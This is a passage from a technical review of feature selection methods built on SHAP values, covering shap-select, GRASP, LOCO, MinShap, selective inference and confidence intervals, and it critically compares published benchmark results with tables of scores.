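| Method | Features kept | F1 score | Selection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| shap-select | 6 | 0.870 | 22 s |
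| Top 15 by SHAP | 15 | 0.869 | 7 s |
| Boruta | 11 | 0.881 | 96 s |
| Recursive elimination | 15 | 0.857 | 13 s |
| HISEL (mutual information) | 30 | 0.859 | 109 s |
| No selection | 30 | 0.859 | – |

Kraev and colleagues write at one point that shap-select had the best test performance, but Boruta did best in their results. All the differences are small. On the test set of about 57,000 transactions, the reported accuracies correspond to 21 errors for Boruta, 23 for shap-select and 25 with all the features. The clearest result is that six features were enough to match the full model. Repeating the procedure on the selected features either removed nothing or made the model worse.

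### Penalties based on SHAP values

Luo, Li and Cao (2026), in *GRASP*, use SHAP scores to guide a penalised regression instead of applying a cut-off to the scores. The method starts with features divided into groups. It trains an XGBoost model, computes mean absolute SHAP values on validation data, and averages them within each group to get a group score $s_g$. It then fits a logistic regression that minimises

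$$\text{loss}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_g \omega_g \|\beta_g\|, \qquad \omega_g \propto e^{-s_g/\tau} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\|\beta_g\|$ is the overall size of the group's coefficients, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\tau$ controls how much the SHAP scores matter, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A group with a high SHAP score gets a smaller penalty. The penalty sets all the coefficients of some groups to zero, and GRASP drops those groups.

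The procedure keeps or drops all members of a group together, so correlated features in the same group cannot displace one another from sample to sample. It does not remove duplicates within a group. Averaging the scores can also penalise a group for having many similar members. If the ten blood markers formed one group, its score would be their average, 0.2, rather than their sum, 2, and with $\tau = 1$ its penalty would be about a third larger than age's.

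Luo and colleagues tested GRASP on predicting deaths in NHANES, a US health survey, and checked the selected features on 15,082 participants in the UK Biobank. They compared GRASP with the lasso, a rule that keeps features with above-median SHAP scores, and AFS, a neural-network method. They started with 76 variables, which became 86 after encoding. For each method, they kept only the features it selected in all five folds of the training data. The performance figures are for XGBoost models trained on those features. The Matthews correlation measures agreement between predictions and outcomes, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

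| | GRASP | Lasso | SHAP above median | AFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 23 | 44 | 43 | 59 |
| Stability of the selection | 0.593 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.258 |
| Accuracy, NHANES | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.878 |
| Accuracy, UK Biobank | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.946 |
| Matthews correlation, NHANES | 0.416 | 0.406 | 0.356 | – |
| Matthews correlation, UK Biobank | 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.142 | – |

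GRASP's main advantage over the lasso is that it kept about half as many features and chose them more consistently, with similar predictive performance. Accuracy is a poor measure here because few participants died. The AFS model had the highest accuracy on the UK Biobank even though it predicted that everyone would survive. With logistic regression as the final model, the lasso's features gave a slightly higher Matthews correlation than GRASP's on both datasets.

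### Cost, tuning and redundancy

The table compares the procedures, leaving out the final model that the analyst trains on the selected features.

| Procedure | Models trained | Main tuning choices | Treatment of redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution selection | Thousands per round | Length and number of orders, features per round, threshold | Recalculates contributions each round; duplicates can enter together if it selects several at once |
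| Top $k$ or threshold | 1 | $k$ or threshold | None; duplicates may all pass or all fail |
| Recursive elimination | One per fold in each round | Features dropped per round, stopping rule | Removes some duplicates, but others may displace useful features |
| BorutaShap | One per round, with twice the features | Number of rounds, significance level, shadow percentile | Keeps them if they beat the shadows |
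| Powershap | At least 10 | Significance level, power | Keeps them if they beat the random feature |
| SHAPoint's selection step | 1 | $k$, number of random features | None |
| shap-select | 1, plus many quick regressions | Significance level | Drops duplicates one at a time |
| GRASP | One XGBoost model and one penalised regression per fold | Groups, $\lambda$, $\tau$ | Keeps or drops whole groups |

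## Selection with control of false positives

A feature unrelated to the target can score well by chance, and the highest of these chance scores rises as an analyst ranks more features. Shadow features give a rough idea of how high noise can score, but they don't test whether a feature is redundant. Formal tests can limit how often noise features are selected. The conclusion an analyst can draw when a feature passes depends on the hypothesis tested, and tests built on Shapley values differ widely in their hypotheses.

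### Why testing after selection goes wrong

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that a feature has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, or false positive. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05 accepts a 5% risk of a false positive when that hypothesis is true.

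That figure assumes that the analyst chose the feature without looking at the outcomes. If ten features are all noise and their p-values are independent, the chance that the smallest p-value is below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Someone who ranks the ten features and tests only the top one on the same data will therefore report a false positive in about 40% of such datasets.

A positive score is not by itself evidence that a feature is relevant. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* that a score based on the reduction in training loss is positive on average even for a feature that is pure noise, because the model uses the feature to fit some of the noise in the outcomes.

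The simplest remedy is to rank the features on one half of the data and test them on the other. This lowers the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, because each step uses fewer cases. Selective inference instead uses all the data for both steps and adjusts the p-value to account for choosing the hypothesis from the same data.

### LOCO, the direct test of redundancy

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains one model on all the features and another on all except feature $j$, then compares their errors. If $v(S)$ is the reduction in expected loss from using the features in $S$, the LOCO value is

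$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\}).$$

Its null hypothesis is that the feature is redundant given all the others, as rainfall and the upstream level are in the river example. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values computed within smaller sets of features if the value function measures prediction error. They conclude that Shapley values take far more computation than LOCO and add little to it.

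Correlation with other features shrinks a feature's LOCO value, so distinguishing it from zero takes more data. In a linear model where a feature has variance 1 and coefficient 1, a correlation of 0.95 with one other feature lowers the value from 1 to 0.0975.

Confidence intervals for LOCO also fail when its true value is zero, the value that matters most for selection. Away from zero, the estimate is approximately normal and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases, but at zero the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and is no longer normally distributed. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the interval by $s/\sqrt{n}$ on each side, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the target, and admit that this and the other known fixes are ad hoc. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* lists an alternative that avoids the normal approximation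 by comparing the two models' losses case by case with a sign test.

### MinShap: the smallest contribution instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti keep the marginal contributions of the Shapley value but take their minimum:

$$\phi_j^{\min} = \min_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the river example, the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. Their smallest contributions, however, are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap selects only $X_3$.

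A feature whose minimum is zero is guaranteed to be redundant only under a condition called null monotonicity, which requires that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also add nothing to any larger one. The exclusive-or violates this condition. Let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone carries any information about $Y$, so each contributes zero when it comes first. Both minimums are therefore zero, and MinShap drops both coins, although together they determine $Y$. LOCO keeps both, because removing either one makes it impossible to predict $Y$ better than chance.

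Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. Their simulations also favor the method. One includes the product $3X_3X_4$, but gives the two features a correlation of 0.5, which makes each informative alone. If the two were independent, each would contribute nothing without the other, and MinShap would presumably drop both.

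They also assume that the target causes none of the features, and state as a lemma that the two assumptions together imply null monotonicity. The graph $X_1 \to X_2 \leftarrow X_3 \to Y$ is a counterexample. Let $X_3$ be a river's true level, $X_2$ the reading of a gauge, $X_1$ the air temperature, which distorts the gauge, and $Y$ the flood damage. Temperature alone carries no information about the damage, but it helps to correct the reading. The proof covers only common effects of a feature and the target, not common effects of two features, such as the reading.

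Suppose the reading is the sum of the temperature, the true level and some noise, which are independent and each have a variance of 1, and the damage is the true level plus further noise. The reading alone reduces the squared error by 1/3, and the reading and temperature together reduce it by 1/2. Temperature therefore reduces the error by 0 when added to the empty coalition, but by 1/6 when added to the reading.

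MinShap's conclusion about the full set of features still holds as long as every variable in the graph is measured. A feature that isn't a direct cause of the target adds nothing once all the direct causes are known, so its minimum is zero. A direct cause adds something to every coalition, because under faithfulness no set of other features can cancel its effect. MinShap therefore keeps exactly the direct causes, here the true level, and so does LOCO.

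In practice, probably nobody has measured the true level. When only the reading and the temperature are available, MinShap drops the temperature and LOCO keeps it. Dropping it is defensible in a search for causes of flood damage, but for prediction it loses a third of the achievable reduction in error.

### Estimating the minimum

MinShap draws $K$ random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time in each order, and retrains the model at each step. It keeps a feature if its smallest gain across the orders exceeds $\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$ standard errors, or about 2.45 standard errors for a type I error rate $\alpha$ of 5%.

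This only works if at least one sampled order shows that a redundant feature is redundant. If all of $s$ other features are needed to make it redundant, a random order places it after all of them with probability $1/(s+1)$. With $s = 8$, the chance that no sampled order does this is 0.3% for 50 orders and 15% for 16, the number Zheng and Raskutti use in some of their simulations. Their proof does not account for this possibility, so in the worst case the false-positive rate could exceed 5% by as much as that chance.

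Adding orders makes a needed feature more likely to be missed, because it has to pass in every one. If it had a 99% chance of passing in each order, independently, it would pass all 50 only 61% of the time. Zheng and Raskutti therefore offer variants that convert the gains into p-values and require a feature to pass in most orders instead of all. These variants rely on the normal approximation, so Verdinelli and Wasserman's warning about zero importance applies to them too.

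The main simulations used 3,000 cases, 20 features and XGBoost models. The table shows how much the selected features overlapped between simulated datasets, where 1 means identical selections. The last column is for a version of LOCO that runs on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected in at least 80% of them.

| Simulation | MinShap | LOCO | LOCO on random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
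| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Plain LOCO kept too many noise features. MinShap did better, probably because a feature has to pass the same kind of test many times. A stronger signal can't be the reason, since the full set of other features is one of the coalitions MinShap considers, so its true minimum never exceeds the true LOCO value. Running LOCO on random halves of the data also repeats the test, and this controlled LOCO's false positives, but it took much longer than MinShap. With small samples, plain LOCO struck a better balance than MinShap between finding real features and avoiding false ones.

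On real data, MinShap's selections were smaller and more stable, but sometimes gave less accurate predictions. With random forests on California house prices, MinShap typically kept three of eight features and had a squared error of 0.346, while LOCO kept seven and had an error of 0.320. For red wine quality, XGBoost models predicted about equally well with either method's selections.

### An exact correction for selection

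Shida and colleagues correct the p-value exactly, but only for one kind of model. For each coalition, they fit a penalised regression on a fixed set of bell-shaped curves, then add curves for feature $j$ and record how much the penalised training loss falls. The feature's score is the Shapley-weighted average of these reductions. They choose the penalty by cross-validation and keep the $k$ features with the highest scores.

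The null hypothesis for a selected feature is that, if the outcomes had no noise, adding the feature would not reduce the loss for any coalition of the other selected features.

Every score is a quadratic function of the outcomes $y$, and this makes the selection step tractable. Let $P$ project the outcomes onto the space of patterns that the test attributes to feature $j$, let $d$ be the dimension of that space, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The test statistic is $r = \|Py\|/\sigma$. If the noise is Gaussian and the analyst fixed the hypothesis in advance, $r$ follows a chi distribution under the null hypothesis, which is the distribution of the length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The correction for selection has three steps:

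1. Hold everything about the outcomes fixed except $r$.
2. Find all values of $r$ for which the procedure would have chosen the same features and the same penalty. This means solving a list of quadratic inequalities, and the solution is a set of intervals $\mathcal{Z}$.
3. Cut the chi distribution down to $\mathcal{Z}$ and compute the p-value from what is left:
$$p = \frac{\Pr(\chi_d \in \mathcal{Z},\ \chi_d \ge r)}{\Pr(\chi_d \in \mathcal{Z})}.$$

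For example, suppose $d = 1$ and the procedure would have selected the feature only if $r$ was at least 1.5. An observed $r$ of 2.1 has an ordinary p-value of 0.036. Since a value below 1.5 would never have led to a test, the correct p-value is 0.036/0.134 = 0.27, and the effect is no longer significant.

The guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, but it requires independent Gaussian noise of known variance and treats the feature values as fixed. The analyst must also choose the curves and the cross-validation folds before seeing the outcomes. Testing only the highest-scoring of the selected features is a further choice based on the data, and the correction would have to account for it. The 5% error rate applies to each test separately, so an analyst who tests many features needs another correction.

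In simulations with ten noise features and 20 to 60 cases, Shida and colleagues selected the top two features and tested one of them at random. The corrected test gave false positives 4.6% to 5.2% of the time, and the uncorrected test 14% to 26%. A Bonferroni correction for every possible selection multiplies the p-value by 1,530 here (17 penalties, 45 pairs and two features per pair). It produced almost no false positives but had less power in most settings.

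The next table shows how often each method rejected the null hypothesis on samples from real datasets, with the Bonferroni figure in parentheses.

| Dataset | 20 cases | 40 cases | 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone | 21% (3%) | 44% (15%) | 59% (33%) |
| Cooling load of buildings | 76% (2%) | 92% (61%) | 94% (98%) |
| Quality of white wine | 11% (0%) | 18% (1%) | 26% (3%) |

These rates measure power only if the selected features matter. The researchers also had to assume a noise level, and they set it to the outcome's total standard deviation, as if the features explained none of its variation.

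The test can correctly reject the null hypothesis for a redundant feature, because the empty coalition is one of those tested and the feature may predict the target by itself. Correlation between features further limits what a rejection shows. Shida and colleagues give an example in which two correlated selected features have exactly the same null hypothesis even though their scores differ. The test statistic and selection intervals are also the same, so both features get the same p-value. Since even unrelated features are slightly correlated in any finite sample, a noise feature selected alongside a relevant one can pass the test because of that correlation.

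The method is also limited to a few features, because it evaluates every coalition. The real datasets had 7 to 11 features. With 11 features, each feature requires 1,024 comparisons of two regressions, and with 30 it would require 537 million. The method can't be run on the gene data that motivate much of feature selection. It doesn't cover mean absolute SHAP values from XGBoost either.

### Confidence intervals for global scores

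Williamson and Feng (2020) define a population version of Shapley importance that doesn't depend on any one fitted model. The value of a coalition of features is the best performance, such as $R^2$ or accuracy, that any model in a chosen class could achieve using only those features. They provide confidence intervals for the resulting Shapley values. The null hypothesis is that a feature adds nothing to any coalition. According to Verdinelli and Wasserman, accurate estimates require sampling coalitions in proportion to the number of cases, which can mean retraining the model thousands of times.

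Here, too, a narrow interval well above zero doesn't make a feature worth keeping. Rainfall in the river example has a true importance of 1/3, and more data would only narrow its interval around that number.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, give the first confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value and the mean squared SHAP value. They explain the true regression function, $\mu(x)$, which is the expected outcome for a case with features $x$, and use the interventional expectation. Simply averaging the SHAP values of a fitted model gives a biased estimate, because the model's errors carry over into the average. For the mean squared SHAP value, they instead average the following quantity over pairs of cases, $(X, Y)$ and $(X', Y')$:

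$$\phi(X)^2 + 2\phi(X)\big[\psi(X, X') - \phi(X)\big] + \alpha(X')\big[Y' - \mu(X')\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the estimated SHAP value and $\psi(X, X')$ is the Shapley value with $X'$ as the only background row. The second term corrects for errors in $\phi$, and the third corrects for errors in $\mu$ using the model's residuals and a weight $\alpha$, also estimated from the data. Small errors in the estimates then cancel to a first approximation.

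The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so this kind of correction does not work on it directly. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which is smooth at zero and almost equal to $|\phi|$ away from zero, and let $\beta$ grow with the sample size.

Their theory requires that every mixture of two cases' feature values could occur in real data. This rules out data with duplicate columns, or data where a mixture could produce a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. If the condition holds, the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues on shuffled data implies that a feature's SHAP values are all zero exactly when $\mu$ does not depend on the feature. If the noise in the outcome is also independent of the features, this is the same null hypothesis as LOCO's, and rainfall has a true score of zero. But the normal approximation again fails when the true score is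 zero. Whitehouse and colleagues keep their intervals valid by setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which can make the intervals too wide for weak features.

### Tests of a model's output

SHAP-XRT, which Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests single predictions. Its null hypothesis is that, once a given coalition of features is known, revealing one more feature leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged. This randomization test draws many random replacements for the unknown features and checks whether the outputs with the feature revealed stand out from those without it. The replacements must come from the features' conditional distribution, which analysts rarely know. A rejection shows that the feature affects what one model predicts for one case, so selecting features for a new model would require a way to combine many such tests.

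*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents its results in a table that looks more like a conventional statistical report. The method takes the $k$ features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values and uses them in a linear regression fitted to the model's output, not to the real outcomes. For each feature, the table lists the coefficient, a confidence interval and a p-value for the null hypothesis that the coefficient is zero in the best linear approximation to the model.

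These p-values are not adjusted for the selection, as Kim and colleagues state, and they can't detect overfitting. In the earlier example, the model is $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the truth is $2x_1$. The regression reproduces the model perfectly, so the harmful $x_2$ gets a coefficient with no error and a p-value of practically zero. A large p-value is no reason to drop a feature either, because a feature that is symmetric around zero can have the highest SHAP score and a coefficient of zero if the model depends on its square.

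The table is more useful for describing a model, because it adds a direction to each score and shows how well the linear approximation fits. In tests that paired features from seven real datasets with simulated outcomes, the 95% intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time on six of the datasets. On the seventh, Californian housing data, the fit was poor and erratic, and the intervals contained the coefficient only 75% of the time.

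The river example illustrates how the methods differ. The last column shows whether each null hypothesis is true for rainfall, a redundant feature that is informative on its own.

| Method | Null hypothesis for a feature | True for rainfall? |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Removing it from the full set does not worsen the best prediction | Yes |
| MinShap | It adds nothing to at least one coalition | Yes |
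| Exact selective test | It reduces the loss in no coalition of the other selected features | No |
| Population Shapley importance | It adds nothing to any coalition | No |
| Interval for averaged SHAP values | Its SHAP values for the true regression function are all zero | Yes |
| SHAP-XRT | Revealing it does not change the model's output for one case and one coalition | Depends on the model and the coalition |
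| φ-table | Its coefficient in a linear approximation to the model is zero | Yes, if the model uses only the level in the town and the table includes that level |

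## How SHAP-based selection compares with other methods

Published comparisons of SHAP with other feature selection methods have conflicting results. Some rank SHAP first, and others rank it below the importance scores that tree models produce during training. The differences in accuracy are usually small, and many of the comparisons have design flaws that could explain them.

### What a fair comparison needs

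The cases used to test a model must not be used to choose its features. Suppose 100 patients, half of them ill, have 1,000 yes-or-no features that are all coin flips. A typical feature matches the diagnosis for about 50 patients, but the best one matches it for about 66. If an analyst picks that feature using all 100 patients and then tests it on 20 of them, it will match the diagnosis for about 66% of those 20. A majority vote of the best eleven features would be right for about 82%. Both rules have a true accuracy of 50%, which the test would show on average if the analyst had chosen the features using only the other 80 patients.

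This error is a form of data leakage. Cross-validation does not remove it if the analyst selects the features first, because the cases in every test fold have already influenced the choice. The analyst has to repeat the selection inside each training fold. Picking the number of features that gives the best test score is also a leak. Nested cross-validation prevents both leaks by using inner folds for every choice and outer folds only for the final test. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) combines nested cross-validation with stability selection, which runs a selector on many resampled datasets and keeps the features it picks in most of them.

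Leakage is most harmful when there are many features and few cases, as in gene data. With 10,000 patients instead of 100, the best coin-flip feature would match the diagnosis for only about 51.6% of them.

In a fair comparison, every method selects the same number of features, since a larger set often predicts better regardless of how it was chosen. The comparison includes random sets of the same size, because a random choice can do well when many features carry the same information. It also covers several datasets, types of final model and random seeds, so that the result does not depend on one lucky split.

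*Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (Kursa, 2013) compared four selectors on gene data and found them equally good for prediction, but they differed substantially in how many genes they kept and how stable their choices were. Even the selectors designed to find a minimal set picked many false positives. Comparisons of selectors should therefore measure stability and how often each selector picks features known to be noise, as well as accuracy.

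### The largest benchmark leaves out SHAP

*SelectArena*, by Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026), is the benchmark that comes closest to this standard. They compared 14 selectors and random selection on 71 real datasets, using five types of final model, five feature-set sizes and three seeds, for 79,875 runs in total. They measured stability over 25 bootstrap samples. In a separate test, they added columns of random noise to each dataset and measured the share of selected features that were real.

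They left out SHAP and SAGE, which they classed as variants of other methods. Each appeared in only one of the 33 works they reviewed, which were mostly surveys and benchmarks. The results therefore provide only a baseline for judging SHAP. The top four selectors for predictive performance were random-forest importance, single-decision-tree importance, mutual information and the F-test. For classification, the F-test scores each feature by how much its average differs between classes, relative to its spread within them. The F-test was also one of the fastest selectors and ranked highest for stability and for rejecting noise.

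Random-forest importance is the total reduction in impurity (how mixed the target values are) from a feature's splits. It resembles the gain measure that Lundberg and colleagues criticised as inconsistent. Its strong performance suggests that a measure can divide credit inconsistently and still pick good features.

Leave-one-covariate-out and the stepwise searches did poorly, partly because of a one-hour time limit. Backward elimination ran out of time in up to 47% of runs, and the program then completed the selection at random.

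### SHAP against built-in importance

The most informative comparison for SHAP is with built-in importance, because both rankings can come from the same trained model, and any difference in performance then comes from the scoring. *Feature selection strategies* (*Journal of Big Data*, 2024) makes this comparison on the card-fraud data that Kraev and colleagues also used. The researchers ranked 29 features with each of five tree-based models, then retrained the same type of model on the top 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both how many frauds a model catches and how many of its alarms are correct. The table shows the number of set sizes at which each ranking was significantly better.

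| Model | Built-in importance better | SHAP better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CatBoost | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 5 |

SHAP and built-in importance ranked features about equally well except with CatBoost, although the paper concludes that built-in importance is significantly better overall. Of the 25 comparisons, 19 were ties. Built-in importance won five, four with CatBoost and one with XGBoost using 3 features. SHAP won the remaining comparison, with XGBoost using 10 features.

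The rankings for extremely randomised trees help to explain the ties. SHAP and built-in importance shared all of their top three features, all of their top ten, and 13 of their top 15. With 3 or 10 features selected, the final model therefore used the same features under either method, so a tie was almost inevitable.

The study has two statistical faults. First, the researchers selected features on the full dataset before cross-validation, so the scores may be too high. This probably did not favour either method, since both used the same data, and the effect is likely to be small with so few features and so many transactions. Second, the significance tests compare average scores from ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation as if they were independent. The scores all come from the same transactions, so the tests make small differences look more certain than they are.

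*A Comparative Evaluation of Model-Based and SHAP-Based Feature Analysis* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for medical records that combine several types of data, describing SHAP as more robust and reliable than built-in importance. Robustness and predictive performance are different criteria, so both studies could be right about their own data.

Glamocak (2023), in *Feature Importance in Imbalanced Binary Classification with Ensemble Methods*, compared SHAP with impurity-based and permutation importance on a larger set of 17 datasets, in which one class was much rarer than the other. He split the data before scoring the features, which avoids the leak in the card-fraud study. Two of the combinations with consistently high areas under the ROC curve used SHAP, one with XGBoost and artificial extra cases of the rare class, and the other with a random forest and fewer cases of the common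 class.

However, two of Glamocak's three selection rules can keep different numbers of features for different methods. They add features in order of importance until they reach 50% or 80% of the total importance. If three features score 8, 1 and 1, the first is enough to reach 80%, but if they score 4, 3 and 3, all three are needed. Glamocak found that permutation importance separated relevant from irrelevant features especially clearly, so these rules may have kept fewer features for it. His third rule, which keeps the top half of the features, is fairer.

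*Strategic inputs* (2025) compares permutation importance with ShapG, another score based on Shapley values, on ten datasets. Each method kept the top 80% of features. Both preserved performance well on the five classification datasets. On the five regression datasets, permutation importance did too, but ShapG's selections made the results noticeably less stable. One of these datasets, on California house prices, has only eight features, so the cut removes just one or two, and a single bad choice could explain a loss there. Mean absolute SHAP values might also have ranked the features differently from ShapG.

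### SHAP against filters, the lasso and Boruta

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2020), in *From explanations to feature selection*, compared SHAP with mutual information, recursive feature elimination and an F-test, using XGBoost on five classification and three regression datasets. They reported that SHAP performed best but took longest. The comparison did not include XGBoost's built-in importance scores, which also use the trained model but need less computation. SHAP may therefore have outperformed mutual information and the F-test because it used a trained model and they did not, rather than because of the SHAP values themselves.

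*Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* (2025) compares a wider range of methods. It tests 14 selectors on four datasets, although one selector, a stepwise search, was too slow to produce results. Two of the selectors use SHAP values. One is the ordinary SHAP ranking, and the other, ISV, adds features one at a time and counts only their interactions with features already chosen.

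| Dataset | Features | Best selector | Compared with using all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 137,481 | SHAP, narrowly | Slightly better |
| Brown corpus (15 genres of text) | 35,366 | Chi-squared test | Slightly worse |
| Arcene (cancer or not) | 10,000 | SHAP | Slightly better |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 34 | Several about equal | Slightly better |

The chi-squared test is a simple filter that checks whether a word is more common in some classes than in others. On the Brown corpus, it beat both SHAP and mRMR, a popular filter that selects informative features that don't duplicate each other. The paper concludes that Shapley-based selection is competitive but that no method is always best.

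SHAP's first place on Arcene also depends on how many features are selected. PPFS, a method designed to find the Markov boundary, chose 12 features. The SHAP ranking needed at least 100 to beat it, so PPFS would have been the better choice for a laboratory that could measure only a dozen.

In finance, *Shapley Feature Selection* (Gramegna and Giudici, 2022) compared three standard selectors with versions that incorporate SHAP. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, with the number of features in parentheses. A model with all 49 features scored 0.814.

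| Selector | Standard version | SHAP version |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.801 (7) | 0.847 (15) |
| Stepwise selection | 0.829 (27) | 0.852 (33) |
| Boruta | 0.848 (26) | 0.845 (45) |

The data do not show a clear advantage for SHAP at a given number of features. The lasso seems to gain most from SHAP, but its SHAP version kept more than twice as many features. The SHAP version of Boruta kept 19 more features than the standard version and did no better. The strongest evidence for SHAP is that the SHAP lasso with 15 features beat standard stepwise selection with 27. But in a second set of results in the same paper, standard stepwise selection was slightly ahead, at 0.867 against 0.863.

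Ejiyi, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Comparative performance analysis of Boruta, SHAP, and Borutashap for disease diagnosis* that SHAP did best on four medical datasets. Averaged over several types of final model, accuracy with the SHAP-selected features was 80.2% for diabetes, 85.1% for cardiovascular disease, 90.0% for Statlog and 99.6% for thyroid disease. Testing several final models is a strength. But Boruta and BorutaShap set the number of features automatically, whereas a SHAP ranking needs a separate cut-off, so the comparison may also reflect how many features were kept. Accuracy is also a poor measure when a disease is rare.

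### Simulations with known answers

Researchers rarely know which features in real data are relevant. Wallsberger and colleagues ran simulations in which the relevant features were known, and SAGE recovered them more reliably than mean absolute SHAP values when there were enough cases.

Their study also includes Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley formula to the variance of the model's output. These did as well as SAGE, with a stability of 0.83 against 0.81 for SAGE and 0.69 for SHAP. Like SHAP values, Shapley effects do not use the target, so ignoring the target cannot by itself explain SHAP's weaker result. SHAP's use of average absolute values instead of shares of variance may have contributed, and so may differences in how the programs estimate the scores.

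Wallsberger and colleagues also tested SAGE and Shapley effects with logistic regression, where an exact search for the best feature set of a given size is feasible. The table compares the stability of these two methods with that of the exact search and a greedy, step-by-step search.

| Selector | Stability, about 5 cases per feature | Stability, about 18 cases per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.77 | 0.94 |
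| Greedy search | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Shapley effects | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SAGE | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With about 5 cases per feature, no method found the right features consistently. Greedy search was the most stable, so it must often have made the same mistakes. With about 18 cases per feature, the exact search found the right features most often, followed by SAGE, then Shapley effects. For a model this simple, searching directly for the best set of features worked better than ranking features by their Shapley values.

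### Why the results disagree

When many features carry the same information, selectors can choose very different sets that predict equally well. On Arcene, the sets of 100 features chosen by SHAP and ISV shared only about 18. On the Enron emails, SHAP and a filter called ECCD also chose sets with little overlap but performed similarly. *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* reports that removing the 200 best words from the Brown corpus and selecting again from the rest made little difference for any method. With SHAP and most of the others, performance was still reasonable after more than 10,000 words had been removed. On data like these, the ranking of selectors may depend on small differences that another sample would reverse.

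A SHAP ranking may also be at a disadvantage on the Brown corpus, which has only 500 documents. Most selectors did best with about 11,000 words, but a tree model trained on so few documents may never split on most of the words. The unused words would then all have a SHAP value of zero, and their order in the ranking would be arbitrary. The chi-squared test scores every word separately, so it can still rank words that such a model would ignore.

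Correlation between features seems to affect the size and meaning of a selection more than its accuracy. The F-test ignores redundancy, yet it was among the best selectors in the benchmark by Schäfer and colleagues. Their Markov-boundary method, which is designed to remove redundant features, was worse than random selection at rejecting noise. This is probably because the benchmark required a fixed number of features, so a selector that discarded near-duplicates may have had to fill the remaining places with noise.

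Glamocak tried removing features when the other features could predict more than 80% of their variance. This did not consistently improve performance or stability. Stable selections can also contain duplicates. When *RobustModelMaker* searched for markers of ovarian cancer among 42 columns, it selected three versions of the protein CA-125 and two of the protein HE4, each from a different test panel. A hospital would probably want to measure each protein only once.

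The studies may also disagree because some use the same type of model for ranking features and for making the final predictions, while others do not. The card-fraud study used the same type for both, whereas Ejiyi and colleagues tried several final models. Schäfer and colleagues found no evidence, for the selectors they tested, that a ranking works better with the type of model that produced it. The lasso did best with a linear final model, but only by 0.5 percentage points. Features ranked by tree importance worked best with TabICLv2, a pretrained neural network for tables, rather than with a random forest or boosted trees. A mismatch between models is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreements, although nobody has run the same test on SHAP rankings at that scale.

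The choice of selector can still matter a lot. With TabICLv2 as the final model, the best selector's improvement over random selection was 15.8 percentage points larger than the worst selector's. Changing the final model changed any one selector's improvement by at most 5.4 points. But the worst selectors in that benchmark were much weaker than the methods SHAP is usually compared with, so the differences between SHAP and a good alternative are likely to be smaller.

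### Accuracy, cost and simplicity

Selection often improves accuracy only slightly, even when it removes most of the features. In the comparison of 14 selectors, performance with the best selection differed by less than 5% from performance with all the features on every dataset. On the Enron emails, most selectors reached their best performance with about 3,000 words, or 2% of the total. The paper recommends always testing a model with all the features, because this quickly gives a good estimate of the best achievable performance.

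In *Feature Reduction in Random Forests with SHAP-Based Importance Scores*, Plechta measured the savings directly. Step by step, she removed the features ranked lowest by a variant of SHAP based on changes in accuracy, and retrained a random forest each time. Her results for two of the three datasets were as follows.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defects | 16 (all) | 95.8% | 77 s |
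| | 4 | 95.7% | 18 s |
| | 3 | 92.9% | 14 s |
| Company bankruptcy | 95 (all) | 96.7% | 993 s |
| | 6 | 97.0% | 52 s |
| | 1 | 96.5% | 13 s |

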